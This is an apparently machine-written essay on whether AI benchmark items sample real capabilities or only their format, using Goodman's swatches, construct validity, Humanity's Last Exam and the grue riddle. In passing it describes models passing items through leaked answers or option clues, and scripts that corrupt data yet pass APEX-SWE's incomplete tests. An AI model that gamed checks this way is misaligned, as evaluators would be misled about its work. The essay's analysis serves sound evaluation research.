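# Whether AI Benchmark Items Exemplify the Capabilities They Target or Only Their Format

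## What it means for a benchmark item to exemplify a capability

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. An item is one of these questions or tasks, together with the rule for marking answers to it. A score summarises a model's marked responses, usually as the share that are correct. People mostly read scores to learn about a capability, such as mathematical reasoning or software engineering. A capability is what a model can reliably do across a range of tasks, including tasks that are not in the benchmark. The target capability is the one that a benchmark's makers or users say its score shows.

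Every item also has features that have little to do with the capability it targets. Its answer format requires a response of a certain form, such as a choice among options, free text or code that passes tests. Its wording could be different without changing the task. Its content may have been in the model's training data, so that the model can recall the answer instead of working it out. Any of these may contribute to a high score, and researchers disagree about what to conclude. Some treat good items as fair samples of the capability. Some think that items show success only at tasks of the same form. Others, following a tradition in psychological testing, hold that an interpretation of a score is justified only as far as the evidence supports it. Much of the dispute depends on what makes one thing a sample of another, a question that the American philosopher Nelson Goodman took up in the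 1960s, using tailors' cloth samples as an example.

### From items to a score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviews 445 language model benchmarks and divides each into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. Its worked example is GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to write short answers to word problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the stored one. Someone makes the claim last, when interpreting the result.

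The scoring itself is simple. For a benchmark of n items, a program gives response i a mark xᵢ, which is 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it isn't. The score is then

S = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n.

This formula contains no term for reasoning. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% use exact matching for at least part of the scoring and 18.5% use multiple choice alone, so scores are very often based only on whether a short answer was correct. Interpreting S as a measure of reasoning requires a further inference. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains why in social science terms. A capability is a construct, a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly the way one measures height.

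### Goodman and Elgin on samples

Goodman argues in *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978) that a sample is a sample of only some of its properties. An upholsterer's swatch, for example, is a sample of colour, weave and texture, but not of size or shape. In Goodman's story, a Mrs. Tricias orders enough cloth to cover a chair and a sofa, and insists that it be exactly like the swatch. The shop delivers several hundred pieces, two inches by three, with zigzag edges. Some months later she picks out a cupcake at a bakery, orders enough for fifty guests, and receives one huge cake. Unlike the swatch, the cupcake was a sample of size and shape, but it was not a sample of age, since she would have complained even more if the bakery had delivered cakes that were two weeks old, as the cupcake was.

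Goodman calls being a sample of a property exemplification. To exemplify a property, a thing must both possess it and refer to it, which means standing for it as a symbol. A swatch has a size as well as a colour, but in the upholsterer's shop it refers only to its colour. The properties a sample exemplifies depend on the circumstances. If someone asks what an upholsterer's sample looks like and Goodman holds up the same swatch, it also exemplifies its size and shape.

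Catherine Elgin, a philosopher who also wrote with Goodman, applied the idea to science. In *Making Manifest* (2011), she stresses how selective exemplification is. A swatch may be square and frayed around the edges, but in its standard use it exemplifies neither property. The property exemplified is not necessarily the most noticeable one, either. A manufacturing procedure's most conspicuous property may be its noise, while in a safety inspection it exemplifies a barely detectable vulnerability to sabotage.

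Scientists therefore often have to work to make a sample exemplify the right property. In Elgin's simplest case, a researcher who wants a water sample to exemplify electrical conductivity first distils out the impurities, because with ordinary rainwater she couldn't tell whether the current came from the water or from what was dissolved in it. In a more elaborate case, investigators test whether bisphenol-A, a chemical used in plastic, causes cancer. They take genetically identical mice in otherwise identical surroundings and give half of them massive doses. The mice still have genes, but the experiment doesn't exemplify them because they don't differ between the two groups. Scientists also tend to agree beforehand on which properties count. In Elgin's *Exemplification*, cardiologists reading an electrocardiogram attend to the shape and frequency of the wave and ignore the colour of the line,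 as they had agreed to do before the test.

A sample refers to a property and, through it, indirectly to everything else that has that property. A mining inspector who samples air from a shaft to learn about the rest of the air has to ask whether the sample is typical of the whole mine or only of a certain depth. Pollsters have the same problem. Elgin says that claiming a poll represents those who share the opinions voiced is true, safe and uninformative, whereas claiming that it represents likely voters, or the whole population, is risky and informative. For a benchmark, the claim that a model succeeds on items like the ones it got right is similarly safe and uninformative, while claims about its mathematical reasoning are risky and informative.

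### One arithmetic item taken apart

An invented but ordinary multiple-choice item reads, "A shop packs pencils in boxes of 12. Maya buys 7 boxes and gives away 15 pencils. How many pencils does she have left?" The options are 4, 69, 84 and 99, and the stored answer is 69.

The maker presumably meant the item to exemplify the reasoning it calls for. A solver has to turn a small story into two operations: multiplying 12 by 7 to get 84, then subtracting 15. The wrong options correspond to recognisable mistakes. Someone who stops after the multiplication gets 84, someone who adds the 15 gets 99, and someone who adds 12 and 7 before subtracting gets 4.

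The options help diagnose errors, but they also give clues to the answer. Both 69 and 99 differ from 84 by 15. A solver who notices this can infer, without multiplying 12 by 7, that 84 is the total before Maya gives anything away and that 69 is therefore the answer. Even a solver who guesses at random has a one in four chance of being right. If a model can work out a share k of such items and picks at random among the four options on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. A model that can work out 60% of them would score 70% on average.

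The wording also hints at the solution, since the numbers appear in the order the solver needs them and "gives away" strongly suggests subtraction. A model trained on thousands of such stories might apply the usual recipe (multiply the first two numbers, subtract the third) without doing anything we would call understanding the situation. Changing Maya's name or the order of the clauses would not change the arithmetic.

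Finally, suppose that the item is on the web. Nobody could discover this from the question alone, because it concerns the item's relation to other documents. It matters only if a copy ended up in the training data of the model under test. The question would then be a leaked item for that model, though it could still be fresh for another.

The item has all of these properties. Its four-option format and the multiplication it requires are equally real, like the swatch's size and colour.

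### Item, response, score and capability

A thing can exemplify only properties it has. Elgin insists on this condition, noting that a piece of seersucker cannot exemplify herringbone tweed. Labeling something does not get around the condition. *Ejemplos elocuentes* (Elgin 2012), the Spanish translation of an essay on scientific models, uses the example of a paint card, where only something that is deep pink can exemplify deep pink, whatever the manufacturer prints underneath. The condition matters for benchmarks because the common claims that an item "measures reasoning" or that a score "demonstrates" it conflate four things with different properties.

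A benchmark item can exemplify only properties it has. The pencil question requires a multiplication followed by a subtraction, so it can serve as a sample of tasks that require this. It cannot exemplify the capability to multiply, because it does not have that capability. Elgin gives a problem worked out in a textbook as an example of exemplification, but the textbook prints a solution that shows the rules being applied, while a test item leaves the solution out.

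The model's response, which is a success or a failure, fills the blank. If the model picks 69, the response exemplifies a correct answer to this item. Whether it is also an instance of two-step reasoning depends on how the model got the answer. If one model does the arithmetic and another recalls a web page, both can return the same letter, but only the first model's response has the property that the benchmark's maker cares about.

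A score is further removed because it summarises the responses and is not itself a sample. The collection of responses can serve as a sample, and it can also have a regularity that no single response has. One correct answer is neither reliable nor unreliable, but eight hundred correct answers out of a thousand varied questions show a pattern.

The capability belongs to the model and covers tasks outside the benchmark. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026), which builds on Goodman's separate riddle about induction, makes the same distinction between a score, which records only the benchmark responses, and the attribution of a capability, which is a claim about the model.

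The statement that an item exemplifies a capability is shorthand for three claims. The item exemplifies a kind of demand. The model's responses to many such items exemplify regular success at meeting that demand, provided that the model met it rather than finding a way around it. The model has the capability if that success extends to tasks of the same kind that aren't in the benchmark. The shorthand is harmless as long as readers remember that each of these claims can be false while the others are true.

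### Two ways for an item to fail

An item can fail to exemplify a capability because the model answers it correctly without using that capability. On an item meant to test multi-step reasoning, for example, the model might notice that two options each differ from a third by 15, or recall a leaked answer. Better labels cannot fix this, so the benchmark's makers have to change the item or the test conditions, or make a weaker claim about what the item tests.

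An item can also fail to exemplify a capability that the model does use, when nothing makes the score refer to that capability rather than another. Suppose a model actually works through the pencil problem. Its response is an instance of multiplying small whole numbers, but equally of reading a short English story, putting two operations in the right order, following an instruction to choose one option, and perhaps logical reasoning in some broad sense. If someone reports the score as evidence of logical reasoning, it is fair to ask what justifies that description over "reading short stories about pencils."

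GSM8K has a mild form of this problem because it gives one score for two skills. According to Bean and colleagues, its makers attributed the difficulty of the problems to a combination of reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues judge the benchmark generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but ask for more clarity when people extend the interpretation to logical reasoning. They suggest assessing how much each skill contributes, for instance by annotating how heavily each problem relies on it.

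Elgin allows that putting something forward as an example typically makes it one. When a naturalist points at a plant and says it is poison ivy, the plant becomes an example of poison ivy, but his companions may still be unsure how closely another plant has to match it, or whether leaf size matters. A benchmark maker's label likewise picks out a property but leaves the same doubts. This is why the scientist distils her water. GSM8K's makers took a comparable step when they gave their own model a calculator. Arithmetic slips then lowered its score much less, and the score depended more on whether the model worked out what to calculate. Bean and colleagues recommend building such an aid into the benchmark itself, so that scores don't differ merely because only some testers supplied it.

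### Textor's objection

The weak point in Goodman's account is the word "refer". Van der Berg (2012), in *Towards defending a semantic theory of expression in art*, sets out the complaint that the account is circular, because Goodman says an object exemplifies the properties it displays and then explains displaying a property as exemplifying it. Mark Textor (2008) objected that Goodman often talks as if samples themselves called attention to their properties, when in fact people use samples to do this.

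Textor's own example is a concertmaster who plays a note before a performance. The other players hear the pitch, and they also recognise that the concertmaster means them to hear it, as the pitch their own instruments should have. The model for this comes from Paul Grice, a philosopher of language. One person can communicate something by putting evidence in front of another and letting the other draw the obvious conclusion, where the evidence is good regardless of what anybody intends. The note is an A whether or not the concertmaster wants it to be. It works as evidence that the players can assess with their own ears, and they don't have to decode it as a symbol. Swatches fit the account as well, because regular use of cloth for one purpose has built up a convention, and no tailor needs to form a fresh intention each time. (Van der Berg reads Textor more gently, as keeping Goodman's idea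 of reference and tying it to somebody's intention.)

*Five Ways of (not) Defining Exemplification* argues that Goodman's notion is clear enough without a definition, and that attempts to define it fail. Elgin's mining inspector is also an awkward case for Textor. Nobody knows what gases are in the bottle until the analysis is done, so nobody can have intended to show that the air is .002% carbon monoxide. Textor could answer that the inspector intends to show whatever the proportion turns out to be. This seems right to the extent that benchmark makers do the same, since they build the test before they know how any model will perform on it.

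If Textor is right, the possession requirement still holds. A response that came from recall does not become better evidence of reasoning just because someone sincerely wants it to be. But there is no longer any point in searching for the property that a score "really" refers to. The question becomes who is using the responses to show what, and to whom. A benchmark's maker may use a set of word problems to show skill at grade-school mathematics, while a company selling a model may use the same problems to show general intelligence. Neither misreads the items, but the responses support the first conclusion far better than the second.

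The audience also becomes more important. The players in the orchestra hear the note, but someone who reads that a model scored 84% has only a report about a sample unless the items and responses are open to inspection. Bean and colleagues sensibly recommend that makers hold back some items so that models cannot memorise them, but outsiders cannot assess evidence from items they cannot see. On this point Textor's account fits benchmarks better than Goodman's, because it explains why a number alone persuades so little. The two accounts give the same verdicts on the pencil item, and the word "exemplify" can stay in use on either of them.

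### Construct validity and its two threats

Psychologists met much the same problem in practice, since they too test for things that nobody can observe directly. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what its makers or users say it measures. For benchmarks, Bean and colleagues define it as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the target phenomenon. Messick describes two major threats to construct validity in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) and thinks that both are at work in every assessment.

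One is construct underrepresentation, where the test leaves out important parts of the target. A benchmark made entirely of problems like Maya's pencils would cover only a small part of mathematical reasoning, even if every correct response were a perfect instance of it. Bean and colleagues give a subtler example. AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A model's success on its problems would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

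The other threat is construct-irrelevant variance, where something besides the target raises or lowers scores. It includes method variance, which is the difference in scores caused by how something is tested rather than what is tested. Messick separates irrelevant difficulty from irrelevant easiness. A test of subject knowledge that demands a lot of reading is irrelevantly difficult for poor readers, whose scores come out too low. A strict output format can have the same effect on language models, and 21.1% of the benchmarks in the 2025 review require structured formats. Irrelevant easiness arises when the format contains clues or the material is already familiar, as when a musician takes a sight-reading test on a piece he has practiced for years. The options in the pencil item contain such clues, and a leaked copy would make the item familiar.

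Irrelevant easiness produces a success that lacks the property the tester wanted it to exemplify. Irrelevant difficulty causes a model that has the capability to give a response that doesn't show it, which the account of samples doesn't make obvious. Testers therefore have reason to be as suspicious of failures as of successes.

Which features count as irrelevant depends on the target, and Messick calls the matter tricky and contentious. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge but part of a broader target such as "mathematical power". Similarly, the reading in Maya's problem is irrelevant to a test of arithmetic but relevant to a test of whether a model can handle everyday quantities described in words. A benchmark's makers can decide which features are irrelevant only after they define the target. In the review by Bean and colleagues,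 78.2% of the articles defined what their benchmark measured, and nearly half of those definitions were contested.

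## The view that good items are fair samples of the capability

On the most optimistic view of benchmarks, a well-made item is an ordinary sample of the capability, like the swatch. If the capability is adding two-digit numbers, a model that adds 23 and 34 has done what the score is meant to measure. Clues in the options, odd wording and leaked answers are faults in particular items that benchmark makers can fix, so they don't show that a benchmark can never be a fair sample.

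### Domain sampling

Domain sampling puts this view into practice. The benchmark's makers first define a domain, the full range of tasks the score is meant to cover. They then test the model on items drawn at random from that domain and use its success rate on those items to estimate its success rate on the rest.

Two-digit addition is unusually convenient because anyone can list the whole domain. There are 90 two-digit numbers, so there are 90 × 90 = 8,100 ordered pairs to add. Suppose a tester draws 400 pairs and a model gets 380 right, which is a score of 95%. With p for the score and n for the number of items, the typical size of the sampling error is about

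√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.95 × 0.05/400) ≈ 0.011,

or 1.1 percentage points. The model's success rate on all 8,100 pairs is then probably between 93% and 97%. The tester learns this without any theory of how the model adds.

The calculation accounts only for chance variation in which tasks were selected. It assumes that every task in the domain had the same chance of selection and that the domain is the one people want to know about. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that call for mathematical reasoning, so benchmark makers collect problems from exams, textbooks and older datasets. Adding more problems from the same sources doesn't make the collection more representative. Makers can still do a good deal to make it representative without drawing at random, for instance by listing the topics in a school curriculum and taking a fixed number of problems from each.

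### Work samples

When a benchmark targets the ability to do a job, the obvious item is a task from that job. An employer can test whether an applicant can repair software by giving her a bug to fix. SWE-bench tests models the same way, using real problem reports from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model receives a snapshot of the code and has to resolve the problem, and automatic tests check the result. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark covering 44 occupations, requires models to produce documents, spreadsheets and similar products, which experts compare with the work of human professionals.

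Such items seem to need the least inference because they are the same kind of thing as the target. Inferring competence at bookkeeping from a set of accounts mostly requires assuming that other accounts are similar, whereas inferring it from word problems requires assuming that word problems predict bookkeeping. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, accept that a benchmark can evaluate its target domain directly if its makers sample from an explicit list of jobs or workflows and judge what the work produces. They think simpler tests can also support forecasts, but only where someone has shown that the tests predict performance in that domain.

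Realistic items can still be a poor sample of a capability. GDPval's public set has only five tasks per occupation, and SWE-bench leaves out code review and deployment. Hua and colleagues repeat a complaint by Raji and colleagues that a benchmark may sample a small part of an occupation but be named after the whole profession.

### Harding and Sharadin's account of capability

A sceptic might grant all this and still say that a capability is more than a run of successes. Harding and Sharadin (2024) give the fair-sample view its best answer in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They adapt an old philosophical idea about human abilities, that a person can do something if she would do it were she to try. Roughly, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it tried. "Trying" here means only that the best explanation of the model's output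 is that the output is directed at the task, so the model doesn't need a will or an intention.

Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. One correct verdict could be luck, so he has to succeed over a range of vases. A failure in one setting doesn't prove that he lacks the skill, because he might have failed only because the room was dark. Finally, even a perfect record is no evidence that he can detect forgeries if he has seen all the vases before and memorised the labels, or if he is sorting them by condition and the forgeries happen to be the battered ones.

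The definition handles all three cases. A model can do X if, under some set of background conditions (such as the prompt and the way the program picks words from the model's predictions), it reliably succeeds at X across tasks when the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at X.

Harding and Sharadin propose checking whether a model is trying to add by changing the question in two ways. Changing "What is 23 + 34?" to "What is 24 + 34?" should change the answer, but rewording it as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" should not. A model instructed to reply "57" to everything gets the original question right but fails the first check. In the full protocol, an evaluator generates many tasks, runs them under several sets of conditions, and discards the outputs that fail a test of trying chosen in advance. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining tasks under at least one set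 of conditions, it has the capability.

On this account, having a capability consists in a pattern, and repeated success on suitable items is direct evidence of the capability because each success is an instance of that pattern. Similarly, watching sugar dissolve in tea is direct evidence that sugar is soluble. The observer still has to generalise from the lumps she has seen, but she doesn't have to infer an underlying property. Leaked items cause no special difficulty for this account. A model that recites leaked answers isn't trying to solve the problems, so its successes don't count towards the general capability, although Harding and Sharadin allow that it has a narrower one in a setting where it never meets a new question.

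However, a lot depends on the word "suitable". If Kevin sees only Yuan dynasty vases, his success is evidence of how he would do with Ming vases only if the two kinds are similar enough, and the definition can't settle whether they are. Harding and Sharadin also concede that their test cannot separate two capabilities that lead to the same behaviour under all conditions. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, so there are few if any irrelevant changes to try. And if a model tries on only a few tasks, even consistent success on those is weak evidence.

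### Designing items as evidence

*ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from educational testing to help makers choose suitable items. The method, evidence-centred benchmark design, requires them to describe their choice at every step, justify it and support the justification with evidence. If a school wanted a benchmark for choosing a mathematics helper for ten-year-olds, for example, the makers would have to justify their choice of problems in this way.

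1. **Intended use.** The makers state which systems they will test, who will read the scores and what decision the scores should inform. Here, the school will use them to pick a helper.
2. **Capability.** They define what they want to measure and connect it to the use. Solving word problems is a candidate, but a homework helper also has to explain things, so they may need a second capability.
3. **Content.** They build a pool of items and explain how each draws out the capability. Teachers could check whether the problem about Maya's pencils really calls for two steps.
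4. **Adaptation.** They fix how models receive the items, including instructions and worked examples, so that an awkward prompt doesn't put some models at a disadvantage.
5. **Assembly.** They choose which items from the pool to use and check that there are enough for each capability. This is where domain sampling comes in.
6. **Evidence.** They decide how to mark each response and how to combine the marks. If they mark only final answers and take the average, they have to show that this average captures the capability they defined in the second step.

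Liu and colleagues used the method to examine three well-known language benchmarks and found gaps at nearly every step. SuperGLUE is supposed to measure general language understanding, partly through a dataset for "causal reasoning", but its paper neither defines causal reasoning nor explains how it contributes to general language understanding. HELM, a much larger collection, uses at most 1,000 items from each dataset, but its paper doesn't describe exactly how they were chosen. HELM also reuses BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions from real users, to measure social bias among other things, without explaining why BoolQ suits that purpose. Liu and colleagues read only the papers that introduced the three benchmarks, so the benchmarks' creators may have had reasons they didn't publish, but readers of the scores can't rely on unstated reasons.

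### Humanity's Last Exam and selection by failure

Humanity's Last Exam is a hard case for the fair-sample view because many of its items look like excellent samples of expert knowledge, but the way its makers selected them looks clearly biased. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

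Before submitting a question, contributors had to try it on leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1. A question with an exact answer qualified only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions qualified and went on to expert reviewers. The public set came from these questions.

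If a model can answer 900 of 1,000 questions that fairly represent expert knowledge, a benchmark maker who keeps only the questions it fails is left with 100, on which the model scores about zero. If the model could answer only 300, the maker would keep 700, and the model would again score about zero. The filtered scores don't reflect the large difference in knowledge between the two cases, because the filter removes the questions the model answers correctly.

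On the final set of 2,500 questions, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design", and attribute the remaining successes to lucky guesses and to models answering differently from one run to the next. But they also present the low scores as highlighting a significant gap between models and human experts. There may well have been such a gap, but these scores are poor evidence of it, since the filter would have lowered them anyway. The comparison with people is also lopsided, because the makers removed questions that models could answer but not questions that most experts would miss.

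Selecting questions that models fail also favours some questions for the wrong reasons. If the stored answer is wrong and a model gives the right one, the program records a failure and the question passes the filter. Reviewers could have caught such errors, but they didn't have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. After audits and corrections, the makers estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set. *HLE-Verified* (2026) points out that it is therefore unclear how much of the difference between models' scores reflects real gaps in capability and how much reflects defects in the questions. The makers' instructions to reviewers also allowed questions below graduate level if the model couldn't answer them.

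Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, objected that building test sets to defeat current models guarantees low scores but obscures the abilities the tests are meant to measure. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) adds that such a set may look harder than it is when the tested model is the one that filtered it. A filter can also go out of date quickly. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), researchers filtered legal multiple-choice items until Haiku 4.5 got only 20.4% right with the question hidden. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, got 51.5% of the same items right under the same condition.

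Filtering can also distort rankings, because a filter may penalise the models used in it, or their relatives. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) found that, on the questions that survived filtering in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a popular knowledge test, the order of models changed more than chance or difficulty would explain. The changes were mainly among models scoring near the level of guessing and in the Llama-2 family, which had supplied half the votes in the filter. The study did not establish any reversal between the filter models and systems not derived from them, so the distortion may be limited.

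Humanity's Last Exam gives a good reason for requiring that models fail its questions. Leading models already scored above 90% on popular tests, and a fair sample of questions that nearly every model can answer would do little to separate them. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a question can stump models without testing advanced knowledge, so they added two rounds of expert review and later removed questions that a web search could easily answer.

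The reply works much better for high scores than for low ones. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, reports that GPT-5, which came out after the questions were public, scored 25.3%. Progress on questions that earlier models failed is a real achievement, unless the answers have leaked. According to the paper, high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest an ability to do autonomous research. This is sensible, though even a score of 80% would not mean that a model knew 80% of what experts know, because the questions are not a random sample of expert knowledge and 41% of them are mathematics.

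### Work that the score doesn't check

Work samples avoid much of this trouble, but a realistic task helps only if the scoring covers all of the work. Hua and colleagues found that scoring often covers only part of it. One task in APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, requires a script that uploads a particular file of user records to a simulated cloud storage service. Six tests check that the script runs and leaves a correctly formatted, non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the uploaded records with the originals.

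Hua and colleagues deliberately wrote three bad scripts. One uploaded five made-up users, one uploaded only the first record, and one scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests. A pass therefore shows that a script can put a file in the right place, but not that the file contains the right records. With one added check, the tests failed the bad scripts and still passed the correct one.

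They then read the tests for all 25 public tasks of this type. In 12 tasks, the tests checked everything in the product that depended on the source data. In 10 they checked some of it and in 3 none, so a product with altered content could pass in 13 of the 25 tasks. Most of these tasks required many records instead of a single value. Hua and colleagues confirmed the problem by running altered scripts in only two tasks and relied on reading the code for the others. Their audit did not measure how often models that pass have done the work wrongly.

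A benchmark can leave some properties unchecked without being flawed. Hua and colleagues call an omission an evaluation gap if the task or the makers' own claims require the missing property. OfficeQA Pro, for example, is supposed to test reasoning grounded in US Treasury documents, but its scoring checks only the final number, which a model might remember from training. By contrast, one GDPval task requires a tool for assessing the risks of grant applicants. In a real office, somebody would also have to approve and file the tool, but the task doesn't require this and GDPval's makers don't claim to test it. The score can still be good evidence about the tool, though not about whether the model can run the grant office.

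## The view that items show only success at tasks of their own form

Sceptics think that a model that answers a thousand word problems has shown only that it can answer word problems of that sort, and that anyone who calls this mathematical reasoning is claiming more than the items show. They therefore think that more careful benchmark making wouldn't be enough, whereas on the fair-sample view it could fix the faults, which are biased selection and incomplete checks.

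### The museum of everything

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) take the title of *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* from a Sesame Street book in which the monster Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world. When Grover thinks he has seen it all, he opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. Raji and colleagues think that using a benchmark to measure "visual understanding" or "language understanding" is the same mistake as claiming that a museum holds everything, because these abilities are supposed to be general and benchmarks are "inherently specific, finite and contextual".

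Their main examples are ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English language tasks that preceded SuperGLUE. Both are specific because people chose the tasks, often for convenience. GLUE's makers began with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues and dropped some for practical reasons, such as licensing problems or models already doing too well on them. The final set doesn't cover pragmatics, the study of how people mean more than they literally say. ImageNet's makers took their categories from a database of English words that other researchers had built for a different purpose.

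A benchmark's context matters because its data come from particular places. About 45% of the images in the 2011 version of ImageNet came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 1.2% from India. A collection based on Hindi image searches would have contained very different pictures of weddings and spices. Raji and colleagues don't think that more data would solve this problem.

The weakest part of the argument is that benchmarks are finite. All samples are finite, and a finite sample was enough for two-digit addition. The complaint that benchmark tasks are chosen for convenience is much stronger, since nobody can draw tasks at random from the whole of language understanding. Raji and colleagues accept that GLUE can show how well a model generalises across GLUE's own tasks. They want benchmarks to be used for concrete, well-scoped tasks, and other methods, such as systematic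 test suites and error analysis, to be used for broad abilities. They mainly object to claims like the one Microsoft made in January 2021, that one of its models beating human performance on SuperGLUE was an important milestone toward general AI.

### Assumptions that scores cannot test

Kalaitzidis (2026) argues in *The Evaluation Trap* that benchmark makers build a theory of a capability into their benchmark when they decide what counts as evidence for it. For example, if they measure learning by how many attempts a system needs to reach a target score, they assume that learning is improvement on a set task. The scores can show which system learns faster by that definition, but not whether the definition is right.

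Kalaitzidis takes as his example a 2026 proposal by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik for machines that learn autonomously. They object that current AI systems learn essentially nothing after deployment, and they invoke cybernetics, which treats learning as correcting errors through live feedback from the surroundings. But their proposed tests compare how many trials a machine and a person need to learn a new task, and how many hours of exposure a machine needs to acquire language at a child's level. Kalaitzidis points out that a system without live feedback could get the same results. He proposes that testers disrupt the feedback and see whether the learning suffers.

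He also thinks that researchers gradually redefine a capability as whatever the benchmark can detect. This goes beyond Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people optimise for it, because here the target itself changes. Researchers may well do this, but an audit of one proposal is weak evidence for a claim about a whole field.

By Kalaitzidis's very strict standard, a benchmark fails if a system that lacks the target mechanism can pass it. Few ordinary benchmarks would meet this standard, because a large enough table of stored answers can pass any fixed list of questions. Harding and Sharadin define a capability as a pattern of success, so they would also reject the idea that it has to be a particular mechanism. Kalaitzidis thinks people should reject his method if standard benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions just as well as tests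 designed by that method do, but he reports no such comparison.

### Goodman's riddle with four options

The logical core of the sceptical case is a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in the 1950s. He invented the word "grue" for anything that is either examined before some future date t and green, or not examined before t and blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and so is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but the first implies that an emerald dug up and first examined after t will be green, and the second that it will be blue.

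Suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 arithmetic problems like the one about Maya's pencils, each with four options, and a model gets them all right. We could describe the model broadly, as solving arithmetic problems (B), or narrowly, as solving them only when they come with four options (N). Both descriptions predict every result on the benchmark. But if a tester removes the options and asks for a number, B predicts that the model will succeed and N predicts that it will fail.

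Probability theory makes the difficulty exact. With E for the results, the odds between the descriptions after the test are

P(B | E) / P(N | E) = [P(B) / P(N)] × [P(E | B) / P(E | N)].

Both descriptions make a perfect score certain, so the last fraction is 1 and the test doesn't change the odds. Another 10,000 four-option problems wouldn't change them either, but ten problems without options could change them a great deal. Researchers have run experiments of that kind.

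In Reynolds's example, a high score on a legal benchmark is consistent with "general legal reasoning", "answering questions about supplied legal texts", and "recognizing patterns in questions drawn from familiar sources". These descriptions lead to different expectations when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires finding the current law. Reynolds concludes that it makes no sense to call a benchmark a good basis for prediction without saying what one wants to predict. A result that strongly supports a claim about further questions from the same template can barely support one about open-ended legal work.

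The argument proves that the items alone aren't enough to decide between B and N, but this doesn't prove N. By including the words "and no others", N implies failures that nobody has observed, so it needs evidence just as B does. Without those words, the narrow description is less likely to be wrong, but it is also compatible with B, since a model that solves arithmetic problems in general also solves the ones with four options.

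Goodman's riddle is also a problem for the sceptic. Anyone who says that the items show success at "tasks of their own form" has already generalised from 1,000 problems to problems the model has never attempted. The results fit the narrower description "solves four-option problems written before 2027" just as well. Goodman's argument gives no reason to stop generalising at the answer format rather than at a narrower or broader category, so the sceptic, like the optimist, has to rely on some background belief about which differences matter.

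Goodman's own solution was that "green" has a long record of use in successful predictions and "grue" doesn't. He thought the date in the definition of "grue" couldn't rule it out, because someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Philosophers still propose alternatives, including Scorzato (2025) in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*. If Goodman is right, we can use "solves arithmetic" to make predictions about schoolchildren because it has a good record with them: a child who does well with four answer options can usually manage without them. It is much less clear how far that record supports the same prediction about a language model.

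### Features that people don't see

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) gives a reason to think that descriptions as contrived as "grue" matter in practice. In a well-known experiment, researchers changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that people couldn't see the difference, and an image classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The usual explanation was that such networks had learned accidental quirks of their training data.

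Ilyas and colleagues challenged this explanation in 2019. They trained networks only on images altered to fool a classifier, and the networks still did well on new, natural images. When the researchers removed the features responsible from the training data, the new networks were harder to fool but less accurate on natural images. The first networks had apparently used patterns that people can't recognise but that do help predict what a picture contains.

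Buckner connects this to the philosopher W. V. Quine's reply to Goodman. Quine thought that people see green things, but not grue things, as alike because evolution favoured creatures whose sense of similarity led to good predictions. A neural network doesn't have this evolutionary history, so it may generalise from properties that people wouldn't think of. A model's success could therefore depend on a feature that the benchmark's makers never varied because they never noticed it.

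The same experiments don't support the narrow description, because the strange features also worked on new pictures. Buckner thinks that some of these features may be real properties that people miss, and that others may be artifacts, which help with prediction but come partly from the method. A lens flare gives good information about where the light is, but it comes from the lens as much as from the scene. He suggests telling the two apart by checking whether very different methods find the same feature, and whether intervening on it changes anything else. His evidence comes from image classifiers, so it shows only that the same could be true of language models.

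### Does training for one coding benchmark help with others?

Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested whether such optimization improves coding in general. They used seven public models whose developers had further trained them on records of AI agents resolving software issues, the kind of work that SWE-bench tests. If the training had improved coding in general, the models should also have improved on other coding tasks.

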